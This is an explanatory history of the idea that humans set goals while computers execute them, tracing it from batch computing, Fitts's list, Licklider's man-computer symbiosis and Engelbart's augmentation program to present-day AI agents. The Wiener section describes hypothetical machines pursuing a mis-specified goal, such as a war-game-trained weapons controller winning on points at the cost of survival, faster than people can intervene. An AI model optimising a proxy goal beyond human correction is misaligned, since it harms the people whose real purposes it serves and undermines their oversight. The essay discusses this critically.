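# People setting goals while machines execute, from Licklider's man-computer symbiosis to AI services

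## The proposal and the terms it needs

Since about 1960, engineers, management scholars and AI researchers have proposed broadly the same division of labor, in which people decide what should happen and computers carry it out. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people to "set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria, and perform the evaluations", while computers did the routine work in between. In *Harness engineering* (2026), the OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo wrote "Humans steer. Agents execute." to describe how his team built a software product for which Codex, the company's coding system, wrote every line of code.

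Several other versions appeared between these two. Douglas Engelbart wanted to raise people's ability to solve problems, engineers worked out how to direct robots from a distance, and business scholars designed computer systems to help managers decide. Developers later built software assistants that guess what their users want, and in 2019 Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services. In all of these versions, people set the goals and machines carry them out. They differ on how much a person has to tell the machine and how many years such instruction will be needed. They differ most on whether choosing purposes and exercising judgment are one human job or two.

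### One task, taken apart

Suppose a sales manager asks for a report on last year's sales. The *goal* is the result the manager wants, stated without the steps that lead to it. Here it is a report that shows how sales went. A *criterion* is a test of whether a result is good enough, or better than another. The manager might require that the total agree with the accounts and that the report be ready before Thursday's board meeting. *Execution* means carrying out the steps, such as finding the sales records, adding them up by region and month, drawing the charts and writing the text.

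*Judgment* is needed wherever no agreed rule settles a choice. For example, a sale could count on the day of the order or on the day of payment. If the company has a rule for this, applying it is execution, but otherwise someone must choose. It is harder to decide whether the report should separately show a single huge order that makes a poor year look good. People who ask for "a report on last year's sales" have not answered such questions, and most have not thought of them.

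Checking compares the finished work with the criteria, and it involves both execution and judgment. A program can test whether the total agrees with the accounts, but it takes judgment to decide whether the report would mislead the board. That judgment depends on why the manager wanted the report, which even a clearly stated goal can leave out. If the board is about to decide whether to close the northern branch, for example, an accurate report that lumps all the branches together is useless.

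*Human direction* is everything a person must tell a machine for its work to serve that person's goals: the goals themselves, the criteria, and any corrections and approvals along the way.

### One sentence or forty approvals

"People set the goals" can describe very different ways of working. Suppose the sales report takes forty steps. The manager might type one sentence and come back for the result, in which case the machine has decided how to handle the order dates and the huge order without telling anyone. Or the manager might watch the work and correct it every minute or so. Or the machine might stop for approval before each step, which would interrupt the manager forty times and require them to understand each step well enough to refuse it.

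In all three cases the manager set the goal and the machine executed it. The first manager had the afternoon free. The third did not, but was the only one who saw every choice before it took effect. We therefore learn little from a claim that people will "set the goals" unless its author adds how often they will have to speak and about what.

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), a scheme for classifying work done with generative AI, has separate dimensions for several things that the slogan combines: task definition, output definition, decision-making authority and the need for an audit afterwards. It divides decision-making authority into 20 levels, a finer version of the "levels of automation" that engineers drew up decades earlier for remote machines.

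### Batch computing

The proposal grew out of frustration with the way people used computers in the 1950s. According to Computer History Wiki's *Batch processing*, a user gathered a program and its data into a single "job" and handed it to an operator, who ran the waiting jobs one after another. This remained typical until well into the 1970s, according to the Computer History Museum's note on Awad's *Cartoon diagram of a typical mainframe job* (1968). Business managers had even less direct contact with the machine. *The Chromium-Plated Tabulator*, Haigh's history of office computing from 1954 to 1958, describes the occupations that grew up around the new computers: analyst, programmer and operator. A manager's request about last year's sales had to go through such people before a computer could act on it.

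People had to give the computer a list of steps because, in Licklider's contrast, people give each other goals but give computers courses to follow. The list also had to be complete. A program could branch according to the results it met, but Licklider wrote that "all the alternatives must be foreseen in advance". An unforeseen alternative, which could be as small as one sales record with no region, stopped the whole process until someone extended the program.

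The computer scientist John McCarthy reported in *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709* (1959) that the computation center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took between 3 and 36 hours to answer a request. Early designers had expected people to write general programs and then spend most of the machine's time running them on new data. In practice, McCarthy wrote, each user had to write a new program, and most of the time went into finding errors, since a working program solved the problem in a single run.

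McCarthy described how programmers searched for errors when they had to decide in advance what to look at. When a program failed, the programmer asked for a printout of perhaps 1,000 of the machine's registers, its small storage cells. The programmer might find the error after looking at 20 of them, but could not have named those 20 beforehand because the contents of one register suggested which to look at next. Asking for them one at a time would have meant at least 60 hours of waiting, so programmers asked for them all at once and left most of the printout unread.

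Licklider used a battle to illustrate the same complaint. The commander formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The following week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer. By then the battle is over, and the answer only suggests a tactic to explore by simulation.

In batch computing, a person gave the machine instructions once and then waited. This looks like the least frequent human direction possible, but the amount of direction was about the greatest, because those instructions had to contain every step and every exception.

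McCarthy's proposed remedy was time-sharing, in which a computer switches so quickly among several users that each gets an answer in about a second. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962), in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, described a working version at MIT that served three users at typewriters, with ordinary batch work running in the background. They expected time-sharing to change how people debugged programs. They also expected scientists and engineers to stop writing out whole decision trees in advance and instead choose each branch when they came to it.

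An early experiment supports them. *Time-sharing and batch-processing* compared the two systems for professionals who used a computer to solve problems and had no interest in programming as such. The costs were equal, but the time-sharing users performed much better. There were signs that they would have spent significantly less if they had stopped once they reached the batch users' level. Both groups set the goals and left the execution to a computer, but the time-sharing group could look at a result and change course while the problem was still fresh.

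### Fitts's list

Under batch computing, the machine did whatever work someone could write out as steps, and people did the rest. Nine years before Licklider's paper, a group of psychologists had tried to find a better basis for dividing the work. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University led ten of them in planning research for American air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared the abilities of people and machines to decide what each should do in such a system. Later engineers called the result Fitts's list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

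| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
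| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and colleagues based some of their entries on measurements. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start leveling an aircraft by its instruments, far longer than an autopilot would. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other entries rested on informed opinion. Judgment was one of the vaguer ones. Their example was an experienced controller who faces a new kind of emergency and draws on similar past ones. They concluded that a system needs people who can do this to the extent that nobody has reduced its operations to set procedures.

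That conclusion treats judgment as whatever is left after engineers have found procedures for the rest, so it shrinks as they find more. The main weakness of dividing work by comparing abilities is that the comparison changes as machines improve. Fitts and colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what later ones would do.

By 2011, when de Winter and Dodou published *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers, and statistical prediction was competing with human judgment. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (2015), de Winter and Hancock put the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering students and to 2,948 people online in 103 countries. Respondents rated machines better than humans at detection, perception and long-term memory,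 all of which the 1951 list had credited to humans. The survey recorded opinions and did not test any machines. There is newer and stronger evidence on judgment. AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, though such tests cover only part of what doctors do.

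Fitts came to doubt the value of listing what people and machines each do better, and called making the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou quote his 1962 argument that anyone who understood how a person performs a function could build a machine to perform it as well or better. The lack of such a machine, he argued, shows only how little psychologists know. Machine learning has since further weakened the case for listing tasks that people do better, because engineers can now train a system to do a task that nobody has managed to describe.

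De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list. They argue that it captures the most important regularity of automation: people automate a function when the machine does it better, and otherwise see little sense in doing so. More detailed models tend to apply only to narrow cases. The list fairly describes what engineers do, but it needs rewriting every few years to serve as a guide to which work people should keep. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024) describes one response, which is to reassign tasks between person and machine as the work goes on instead of keeping a fixed division.

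Newer accounts of what machines are good for also depend less on machines outperforming people at each task. Schneier on Security's *Where AI Provides Value* (2025) counts scope as a separate advantage: a chatbot may be worse than a skilled person at every task it does and still be valuable, because no one person can do them all.

Another objection is that automation changes the people who remain. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that handing a task to a machine creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Fitts and colleagues had already identified an important case. They considered four possible designs for air traffic control, ranging from full automation to human control with better displays. They thought the design in which machines run everything and people stand by for emergencies would often work badly. People who watch a machine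 for hours grow bored and inattentive, and someone who has not followed the traffic cannot suddenly take charge of it. They suggested that machines should monitor people instead. The same problem arises when a manager is expected to approve forty steps with care.

The list does not include choosing goals. The purposes of air traffic control, safety and efficiency, were set before the psychologists began, and they compared the abilities of humans and machines to serve them. Machines could therefore take over every item in the human column without settling who decides what the system is for.

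### What to ask of each version

We can compare versions of the proposal by asking the same five questions about each: what the person supplies (a goal alone, or also criteria, judgment and approval), how often they supply it, why the machine can't do without it, how long the authors expected the need to last, and what happened.

The reason a machine needs a person requires the most care, because different kinds of need end in different ways. The machine may lack an ability, in which case a better machine removes the need. It may lack information that only the person has, such as the plan to close the northern branch. Greater ability does not supply that information, but a machine that asks good questions or has read the company's correspondence will need the person to tell it less. Or people may refuse to hand over a decision, however well a machine would make it, in which case the need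 lasts until they change their minds.

Fitts's group wanted people to supply perception, improvisation and judgment because the machines of 1951 lacked these abilities. People would do this continually, so that controllers stayed active instead of merely watching. The group expected people to have intensive duties in air navigation and traffic control "for a good many years to come", and sixty years later de Winter and Dodou still reported that pilots would matter for the foreseeable future. The forecast held up better than the reason behind it, since people kept the work even after machines had acquired several of the abilities they lacked in 1951.

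## Licklider's man-computer symbiosis, 1960

Fitts and his colleagues had divided up an existing job. Nine years later, Licklider focused on people who think for a living and often cannot say what they want from a computer until they have seen some results. He had come to computers through air defense. He told Aspray and Norberg, in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), that he joined an MIT air defense study that needed one psychologist to go with its 20 physicists. He then helped start a group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that worked on how radars and computers should present information to people.

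Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. Only one species of insect pollinates the fig tree, and the insect's larva lives inside the tree's ovary, so neither can do without the other. He hoped that people and computers would form an equally close partnership, which would "think as no human brain has ever thought", and he wrote that none existed in 1960. The comparison is inexact in that people would set the goals for both partners, which neither the tree nor the insect does.

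### Two aims

Licklider's first aim was for computers to help people formulate problems. He granted that anyone who can think a problem through in advance doesn't need symbiosis. But he thought that people would solve many problems faster through guided trial and error, with the computer "turning up flaws in the reasoning" along the way, and that they could not formulate some problems at all without a computer's help. He quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who saw the difficulty as finding out what the question is.

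Licklider already knew this kind of work from using an analog computer, a machine that represents quantities as voltages instead of digits. He told Aspray and Norberg that it solved one of his models 30 times a second and displayed the result, so he could turn the knobs and watch what happened. He then programmed the model on a cheap digital computer at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the consulting firm he had joined in 1957, and a run took two and a half days. A person can discover which question is worth asking by turning a knob and watching the curve move, but has to choose the question beforehand when each curve takes days to produce.

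The second aim was to make computers useful in "real time", when there was no time to wait for a program. Without this, a commander might get his answer after the battle, and Licklider warned against counting on more than ten minutes for a critical military decision. By contrast, he thought a corporation president would take up symbiosis only as a hobby, because business moved slowly enough for briefings and computer specialists could deal with the machines. A sales manager who wanted a report would still have had to ask a specialist for it.

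To achieve both of his aims, Licklider wanted people to give computers frequent, incomplete instructions instead of the complete instructions that batch computing required at the start.

### Who does what

Licklider called the human contributions to man-computer symbiosis "approximate and fallible, but leading". Suppose a researcher suspects that noise makes speech harder to understand only above a certain loudness. In Licklider's division of work, the researcher supplies this hypothesis and remembers that somebody published something relevant shortly after the war, and roughly in which journal. The computer turns the hypothesis into a model, finds the data the researcher loosely described and shows it to the researcher for approval. It tests the model and plots the graphs, in several ways if the researcher is unsure what to look for. The researcher judges the result and decides what to try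 next.

People would also handle very improbable situations. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that the chance of meeting one is often too large to neglect. People would also fill the gaps when the computer had no routine that applied.

Licklider left some evaluation to the computer. It would make "elementary evaluations" of possible courses of action when the evidence allowed a formal statistical analysis. It would also attempt some diagnosis and pattern recognition, though with "a clearly secondary status". He expected the human and computer contributions to blend until they were hard to separate. For example, a person and a computer might both recall relevant precedents, and the computer might then propose what the person's intuition already favored.

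Licklider contrasted symbiosis with two existing arrangements. In what the engineer J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", the person supplies the initiative, the direction and the criterion, and the machine only extends the person's arm or eye. In semi-automatic systems, people help the machine by doing whatever was left after the designers tried and failed to automate everything.

The leading example was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the American air-defense network of radars and computers. In a 1958 report to the Air Force, Licklider complained that SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine" (quoted in Kita, 2003, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*).

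Licklider's own allocation complicates this contrast because it gives people two of the leftover jobs, handling improbable cases and filling gaps in the program. Whether a system is symbiotic or semi-automatic therefore depends on what else the people do. An operator who only stands by for exceptions grows bored and loses track, as Fitts's group had warned. But a researcher who has been steering the work throughout knows what the computer was doing when it stopped.

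### A time study with one subject

To argue that computers could help with thinking, Licklider needed to know how thinkers spend their time. He could find no study of this, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during working hours. Record-keeping soon became his main activity, so he scaled the plan back.

Licklider spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He searched for information, calculated, plotted graphs and spent hours telling an assistant how to plot them. When the graphs were finished, he saw the relations immediately. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech at different ratios of speech to noise. No two experimenters had defined or measured that ratio in the same way. He calculated for several hours to make their results comparable, then found what he needed to know in a few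 seconds.

In a forty-hour week, 85 percent comes to 34 hours of preparation and leaves 6 hours of thinking. If a computer did all the preparation in no time, the week's work would take those 6 hours, and the person would work 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7, times as fast. This is an upper limit. If the computer only makes preparation *k* times as fast, the speedup is

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/*k*)

which is about 4.3 when preparation goes ten times as fast and only 1.7 when it goes twice as fast. The limit also depends heavily on the measurement. Had preparation taken 80 percent of the time, the limit would be 5, and at 90 percent it would be 10.

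Licklider's own examples suggest that people would still have to do some of the preparation. He spent hours directing an assistant, and a computer would have needed instructions too. Reconciling six definitions of a ratio takes a lot of arithmetic, but someone must first judge which conversions are fair.

Licklider studied only himself, so his analysis could show that such a working life existed but not that it was average for scientists. That one case was reason enough to build a better machine and see whether it helped. Licklider also decided what counted as preparation, and he changed jobs that year partly to work with digital computers. He called the analysis preliminary and informal, and said he hoped his case was not typical but feared that it was. In *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, the computer scientist Robert Fano described the study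 as "detailed and lengthy" and thought it validated the case for symbiosis, but one man's log is too little evidence for that conclusion.

Licklider also noticed that his choice of problems had depended, "to an embarrassingly great extent", on whether the clerical work was feasible. The calculation above leaves this out because it is based on the person doing the same thinking, only sooner. A researcher who no longer has to plot by hand may take on different problems. Easier execution can therefore change people's goals, even when people alone choose them.

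### Courses and goals

A computer saves effort only if telling it what to do is easier than doing the work. Licklider thought the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. He attributed part of the difference to the fact that computers are given steps to follow, while people are given goals. Giving a person a goal also suggests why the task is worth doing and how to tell when it is finished.

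Licklider wrote that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with the whole route written out. Instead, travelers keep trying to reduce the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog", a joke he adapted from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Someone who meets a closed road can use the goal to choose a better alternative, while a list of turns is no help once one of them is impossible.

Licklider saw two ways to work toward instructing computers by goals. One was to write programs that find their own procedures. A "hill-climbing" program, for example, starts with an attempted solution, makes a small change, and keeps the change if the result scores higher. The person supplies a goal and a way of scoring attempts, and the program finds the steps. Licklider expected computers to manage this "in due course", but he regarded the achievements so far as demonstrations in principle. Scoring the attempts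 can be the hard part, for example when the goal is a sales report that must not mislead the board.

The other path was to give people ready-made routines that they could call by name and combine as they worked. The sales manager might call a routine that totals sales by region, look at the result, and then call another that charts the northern branch month by month. The manager still specifies a course, but in a few large steps instead of thousands of small ones, and can choose each step after seeing the last result. Licklider considered this path simpler and likely to succeed earlier. He thought programmers had neglected it because no existing computer could make good use of a language made of such routines.

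A person who calls named routines decides what to do after each step, while a program that finds its own procedure makes those decisions itself. AI agents that accept goals in plain language now combine the two approaches by deciding which named routines to call.

### "At least in the early years"

Licklider wrote in the summary of his paper that people would set the goals, but in the body he added the qualification "of course, at least in the early years". He thought symbiosis was probably not the final form of complex technology, and that machines might in time outdo the human brain in most functions then considered exclusively human. He already saw signs of this in Herbert Gelernter's plane geometry program, which proved theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" rather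 than argue with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence.

Before that, people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together during "a fairly long interim." An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500."

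The forecast was loose partly because of its purpose. According to Kita, by 1958 Licklider was using the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" in an Air Force committee on the roles of people in future systems, to argue against the full automation that many planners then wanted. In the committee's report, he estimated that thinking machines were 10 to 20 years away. To persuade the Air Force, he only needed the wait to be long enough to make the partnership worth funding, and any figure in his range would do. He was not hostile to AI research and later funded a good deal of it.

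The estimates concern only when machines will think well enough to work alone. Licklider gave no reason why goal-setting should pass to them at the same time. A lawyer may understand the law far better than a client and still pursue the client's goals. Similarly, a machine could have better judgment than people and still serve purposes they choose, unless people handed over that choice or lost control of it. His phrase "early years" covers both setting goals and exercising judgment, but he did not say whether he expected people to give them up together.

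### Wiener's objection

Two months after Licklider's paper appeared, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, questioned whether people who give a machine its purpose can count on controlling what it does. Wiener had given the article as a lecture the previous December, so it was not a reply to Licklider. Licklider did know Wiener, having regularly attended the weekly discussion circle that Wiener ran in Cambridge after the war.

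The argument holds even if the machine is only faster than its user, not more intelligent. Wiener allowed that people may in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but they may do so long after it has finished, when criticism can no longer prevent any harm. Similarly, a driver may react too late to avoid hitting a wall. The problem is worse with machines that learn. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

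Wiener added that stopping a machine takes information as well as power. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles, but gets no signals about the position of the limbs and so cannot stand up. Similarly, a working off switch is little help to someone who cannot tell when to use it.

Speed is most dangerous when the purpose is wrong. A factory owner whose program maximizes bottle production may go bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Its designers could not train it on real wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has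 started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

Close interaction works well for the kind of work Licklider knew best. A scientist who looks at each graph before asking for the next doesn't have to get the purpose right at the start, because the work is meant to revise it and nothing irrevocable happens between graphs. Time-sharing also helps. Licklider favored it because a large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person, but it also lets the computer serve other users while each person stops to think.

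Interaction would have helped the owner of the bottle factory less, though he had six months to intervene. He could have consulted the computer every day and learned nothing useful if it reported only the number of bottles made. He presumably wanted profit, so output was the wrong criterion, and he needed sales figures to see the mistake. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener called the danger from computers "essentially intellectual laziness", which describes this owner well.

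Interaction hardly helps in a ten-minute war, because the computer can propose actions faster than the commander can check the reasoning behind them, and no one can undo the result. The commander can still approve or refuse each proposal, but has no time to understand it, like a manager who must approve forty steps in a hurry.

The two paths to goal-based instruction also differ in how long the machine may run unchecked. A named routine returns control to the person when it ends, while a program that finds its own procedure may take a million steps before it displays anything. Better programs of the second kind need less human direction, which leaves longer intervals in which a program given the wrong purpose can do damage unseen.

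Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will, and held that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from the programmer's. The two men disagreed about whether a machine can be original, but the danger Wiener described does not depend on the answer, because his bottle factory has no will and ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified.

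### What was built, and how the forecast fared

In October 1962 Licklider became the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which paid for computer research on behalf of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to Fano, the research program Licklider launched there was the one he had outlined in 1960. Licklider visited MIT in mid-October, and by mid-January he had a formal proposal for Project MAC, which Fano went on to direct.

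Most of the early money went to time-sharing. Kita found that eight of the first nine organizations the office funded in 1963 had some connection with it. Licklider's group at BBN had already tried time-sharing on a small computer, the PDP-1, by dividing its screen into quarters with one user in each. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that the machine was too weak to be worth sharing, and that his group did it "just to prove it could be done".

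Time-sharing gave many people access to a computer, but not the close coupling Licklider had described, in which a person and a computer draw and write on the same surface. Kita points out that the early systems could not support heavy use of screens. When Licklider funded Engelbart's group, he asked it to work through a distant time-shared computer instead of the local machine Engelbart had proposed, and the group produced little in the first year. Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider in 1964, put more weight on graphics. Later directors linked the office's research centers in the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. Licklider had imagined a similar but more centralized network of "thinking centers" in his 1960 paper.

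Sutherland took the end of the interim more seriously than Licklider had. Kita quotes him asking what becomes of a laboratory where mathematicians prove theorems with a computer's help if a machine can prove new theorems all by itself. "It's useless," Sutherland answered. He predicted that in the distant future computers would sense and act on the world directly, and that interest in such systems would replace interest in human-machine partnerships.

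More than forty years later, Lesh, Marks and colleagues (2004) wrote in *"Man-Computer Symbiosis" Revisited* that programs rarely came close to the partnership Licklider had described. Most computers still responded in a routine way to explicit instructions, and people did all the planning. They wrote that this kind of collaboration was "happening later than Licklider had predicted", but they still expected it to come.

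Lesh and colleagues' own prototypes show both the promise and the difficulty of symbiosis. One let people guide a program that searched for good solutions to problems such as planning a truck's deliveries. The user could see where a route nearly crossed itself, which is seldom efficient, and mark the stops that the program was free to change. In tests, ten minutes of guided search gave results as good as an average of 70 minutes of unguided search. This is evidence for symbiosis, although the comparison doesn't count the attention that guided search required from the user. Lesh and colleagues also saw a reason to involve people in the fact that the program usually solves a simplified version of the problem, while the user knows about constraints that nobody wrote down.

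Another of their programs operated a video recorder. When a user stated the goal of recording a television show, the software displayed the schedule and asked which show to record. But it took the steps from a "recipe" that programmers had written in advance, so people still supplied the course as well as the goal.

Later readers have distinguished the paper's influence from whether its forecast came true. *Revisiting the Human-Machine Symbiosis*, published by the Computing Research Association 56 years after the paper, credited Licklider with much of the way people now experience computing, but its author felt no partnership with desktop machines. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) was struck by the idea that augmenting human intelligence might be a temporary stage on the way to full automation, yet last long enough to deserve thought. He was unimpressed by the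 AI programs Licklider had cited, though they must have looked like rapid progress at the time.

The date of 1980 was wrong, and so was the estimate of five years to build symbiosis. The range of 10 to 500 years was so wide that it could hardly be wrong. The order of events has held up least well. Licklider expected people to work closely with computers for many years before computers could work alone. But computers that people can "think in interaction" with, as with a colleague, came into common use only when systems could converse in ordinary language. Within a few years, engineers were giving systems of the same kind whole software projects to carry out.

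## Engelbart's program to augment human intellect, 1962

Licklider wanted a computer that could work as a person's partner, while Engelbart, whose laboratory Licklider helped to fund, saw the computer as the latest in a long line of tools for making people more capable. In the Smithsonian Institution's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994), he said he had chosen this work as his career early in 1951 because the world's problems seemed to be growing in complexity and urgency faster than people's ability to deal with them. At the time he knew about computers only from a book, but he had been a radar technician in the Navy, so he found it easy to believe that a computer could make anything happen on a screen.

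*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report to the Air Force from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, set out the program. Engelbart defined augmenting intellect as increasing people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He had in mind the professional problems of diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers, whether those problems lasted twenty minutes or twenty years.

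### A person with tools, language, methods and training

Engelbart studied a trained person together with everything the person uses to think and work. He called this combination the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language includes the concepts people use to divide up the world and the symbols for those concepts. Methodology means the procedures and strategies people use to reach a goal. Training gives people the skill to benefit from the other three.

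Someone who grew up in a culture without cars or committees cannot drive through traffic or call a committee meeting, even with ordinary senses, muscles and brain. Training can close that gap in small steps. Engelbart concluded that a person's effectiveness has "little likelihood of being intelligence limited", and that redesigning the whole system around people could help them achieve much more.

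Engelbart looked for the source of intelligence by imagining a computer taken apart. An impressive program consists of statements in a programming language, each statement consists of simple machine commands, and the commands run on circuits made of transistors. None of these parts is intelligent, so he inferred that the intelligence depends on how they are organized. He thought the same was true of nerve cells. Organizing a person's existing abilities better should therefore produce more intelligence without any change to the brain. He saw no reason the gains could not be comparable to those in travel since the days of horses and sailboats.

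The argument gives a good reason to work on organization, but it doesn't show that native ability sets no limit. Faster transistors also improve a computer, even if its organization stays the same. Engelbart admitted that no existing theory could evaluate a person and their tools as a whole, and that he would have to experiment.

### Who supervises the writing of a memo

Engelbart described all work as processes made up of smaller processes. He used the term explicit-human processes for those that people carry out entirely by themselves, such as composing a sentence in their heads. Artifacts carry out explicit-artifact processes without human intervention, as when a typewriter's linkage turns the movement of a key into a printed letter. Composite processes combine the two and include almost everything people think of when planning a day's work.

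Engelbart's main example, which he used again in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), was writing a memo. The writer plans it, develops the subject matter, composes the text, produces a copy and distributes it. For a one-paragraph memo, the writer can do the first three steps mentally and needs artifacts only for the last two. For a long memo, all five steps are likely to combine mental work with the use of artifacts, because the writer also needs paper for outlines and successive drafts.

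Someone must also decide when to stop planning and start composing, and whether the draft needs another revision. Engelbart called the ability to make such decisions the *executive capability*. People use it to select, order and supervise the other processes. He thought it came from a mixture of "habit, strategy, rules of thumb, prejudice, learned method, intuition" and unconscious influences, so it includes much of what this reference calls judgment.

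Processes are nested inside one another. In another of Engelbart's examples, a person telephones to arrange a committee meeting. The meeting is needed to settle a budget policy, which is part of estimating how many staff to hire. The meeting is the goal of the call but only a step toward the budget policy. "People set the goals" is therefore ambiguous until we know at which level they set them. A manager who sets only the budget policy delegates much more than one who also decides whom to telephone.

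Engelbart considered executive work necessary but demanding. He compared it to layers of contractors who plan, write specifications, hire subcontractors and supervise them, while only the people at the bottom produce anything. In intellectual work, one person has to fill all of these positions, so supervision takes attention away from the problem itself. The burden grows when people learn as they go, because each new insight can change the specifications at every level.

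He expected significant gains even if computers only made this executive work more efficient, because people could then give more time and thought to the problem themselves. Lopopolo's team had quite different priorities and steered so that its members would not have to write code.

### The architect and the clerk

Engelbart illustrated the program with an imaginary architect, who designs a building at a screen about three feet on a side. A computer, which Engelbart called the architect's "clerk", controls the screen. The architect has already thought of several layouts, and the clerk holds the survey data. He then gives direction at each of these points, using a pointer and a small keyboard:

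| The architect's direction | The clerk's response |
|---|---|
| Show the site in perspective | Draws the steep hillside, the road above it, the trees that will stay and the utility connections |
| Measure between these two points | Displays the distance and elevation |
| Excavate from this reference line | Draws an excavation and revises it twice |
| Show the site from above, and keep a list of things to study later | Changes the view and displays each item |
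| Add a six-inch slab floor and concrete walls eight feet high | Draws the structure |
| Find information in a handbook, and bring back the working lists | Displays them for the architect to use and revise |
| Add these surfaces, and move the building about five feet | Redraws the building |
| Put these fixtures in this room, and show it | Displays the room from any angle |
| Check whether glare from the windows could blind a driver | Calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings |
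| Follow each occupant through the day | Lets the architect see how doors swing and where people need light |
| Combine all the occupants' days | Finds where people will crowd together and when they will use the most power and water |

The architect can then store the design and the reasoning behind it on tape. A builder, a client or another architect can explore it and add notes.

The architect keeps his goal and most of his criteria to himself and gives the clerk a long series of small requests, much like someone calling Licklider's ready-made routines by name. The clerk calculates the glare because the architect thought to ask about it, and the architect must still decide whether half an hour of glare on summer mornings is acceptable. If he had forgotten to ask, the building would have gone ahead with a dangerous window. Engelbart did expect the computer to detect some of the user's inconsistencies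 automatically.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* describes a computer that responds very rapidly to "a minimum amount of information supplied by the human". Unlike a user of batch computing, the architect in its example gives the computer short requests one at a time, but he has to watch the screen almost constantly.

### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart wanted to know how a better way of handling symbols would change people's thinking, but found it simpler to try a worse one. He fastened a pencil to a brick and compared it with ordinary tools for writing the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." *Augmenting Human Intellect* gives these times:

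| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 |
| Pencil tied to a brick, in large letters | 42 |

With the brick, handwriting took more than three times as long. Writing larger letters recovered some of the speed, but writing the passage twice tired the arm.

Engelbart then asked what would have happened to a civilization whose people had brains as good as ours but no writing tool easier to handle than a brick. They would have kept records differently, so their commerce and government would have developed differently too. Fewer people would have attempted long calculations or careful written arguments, because these would have taken so much effort. He expected such people to learn more slowly, experiment less with new ideas and form different concepts. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits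 its view of the world. Engelbart added that the tools people use to handle symbols affect both their language and their ability to think.

The measured times show only that people write more slowly with a clumsy pencil they haven't practiced using. The rest is a thought experiment, and people with brick-sized pencils might have found other ways to develop complex ideas, such as relying more on memory and speech. Engelbart claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation" for his hypothesis.

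He also imagined an improvement of about the same size, a typewriter with a stylus that copies any line the writer passes it over. A writer could quickly assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones and could start before putting the ideas in order. Elaborate files of notes would become worth keeping because they would be easy to reuse. A small change to a low-level process could therefore lead people to reorganize most of their work. Licklider's choice of problems had likewise depended on how much clerical work they involved.

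### Better machines give people more to direct

The writer with the copying stylus has less typing to do but more drafts to choose from. Engelbart expected this pattern to continue. Better tools for handling symbols would help people form better concepts, and they could use those concepts to organize more powerful processes, including some previously too complicated to manage. He called this cycle "regenerative" and complained that most people imagined only one improvement, a computer that speeds up the work they already do.

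Licklider expected people to direct computers only until machines could think on their own, whereas in Engelbart's cycle a person stays in charge for as long as the improvements continue.

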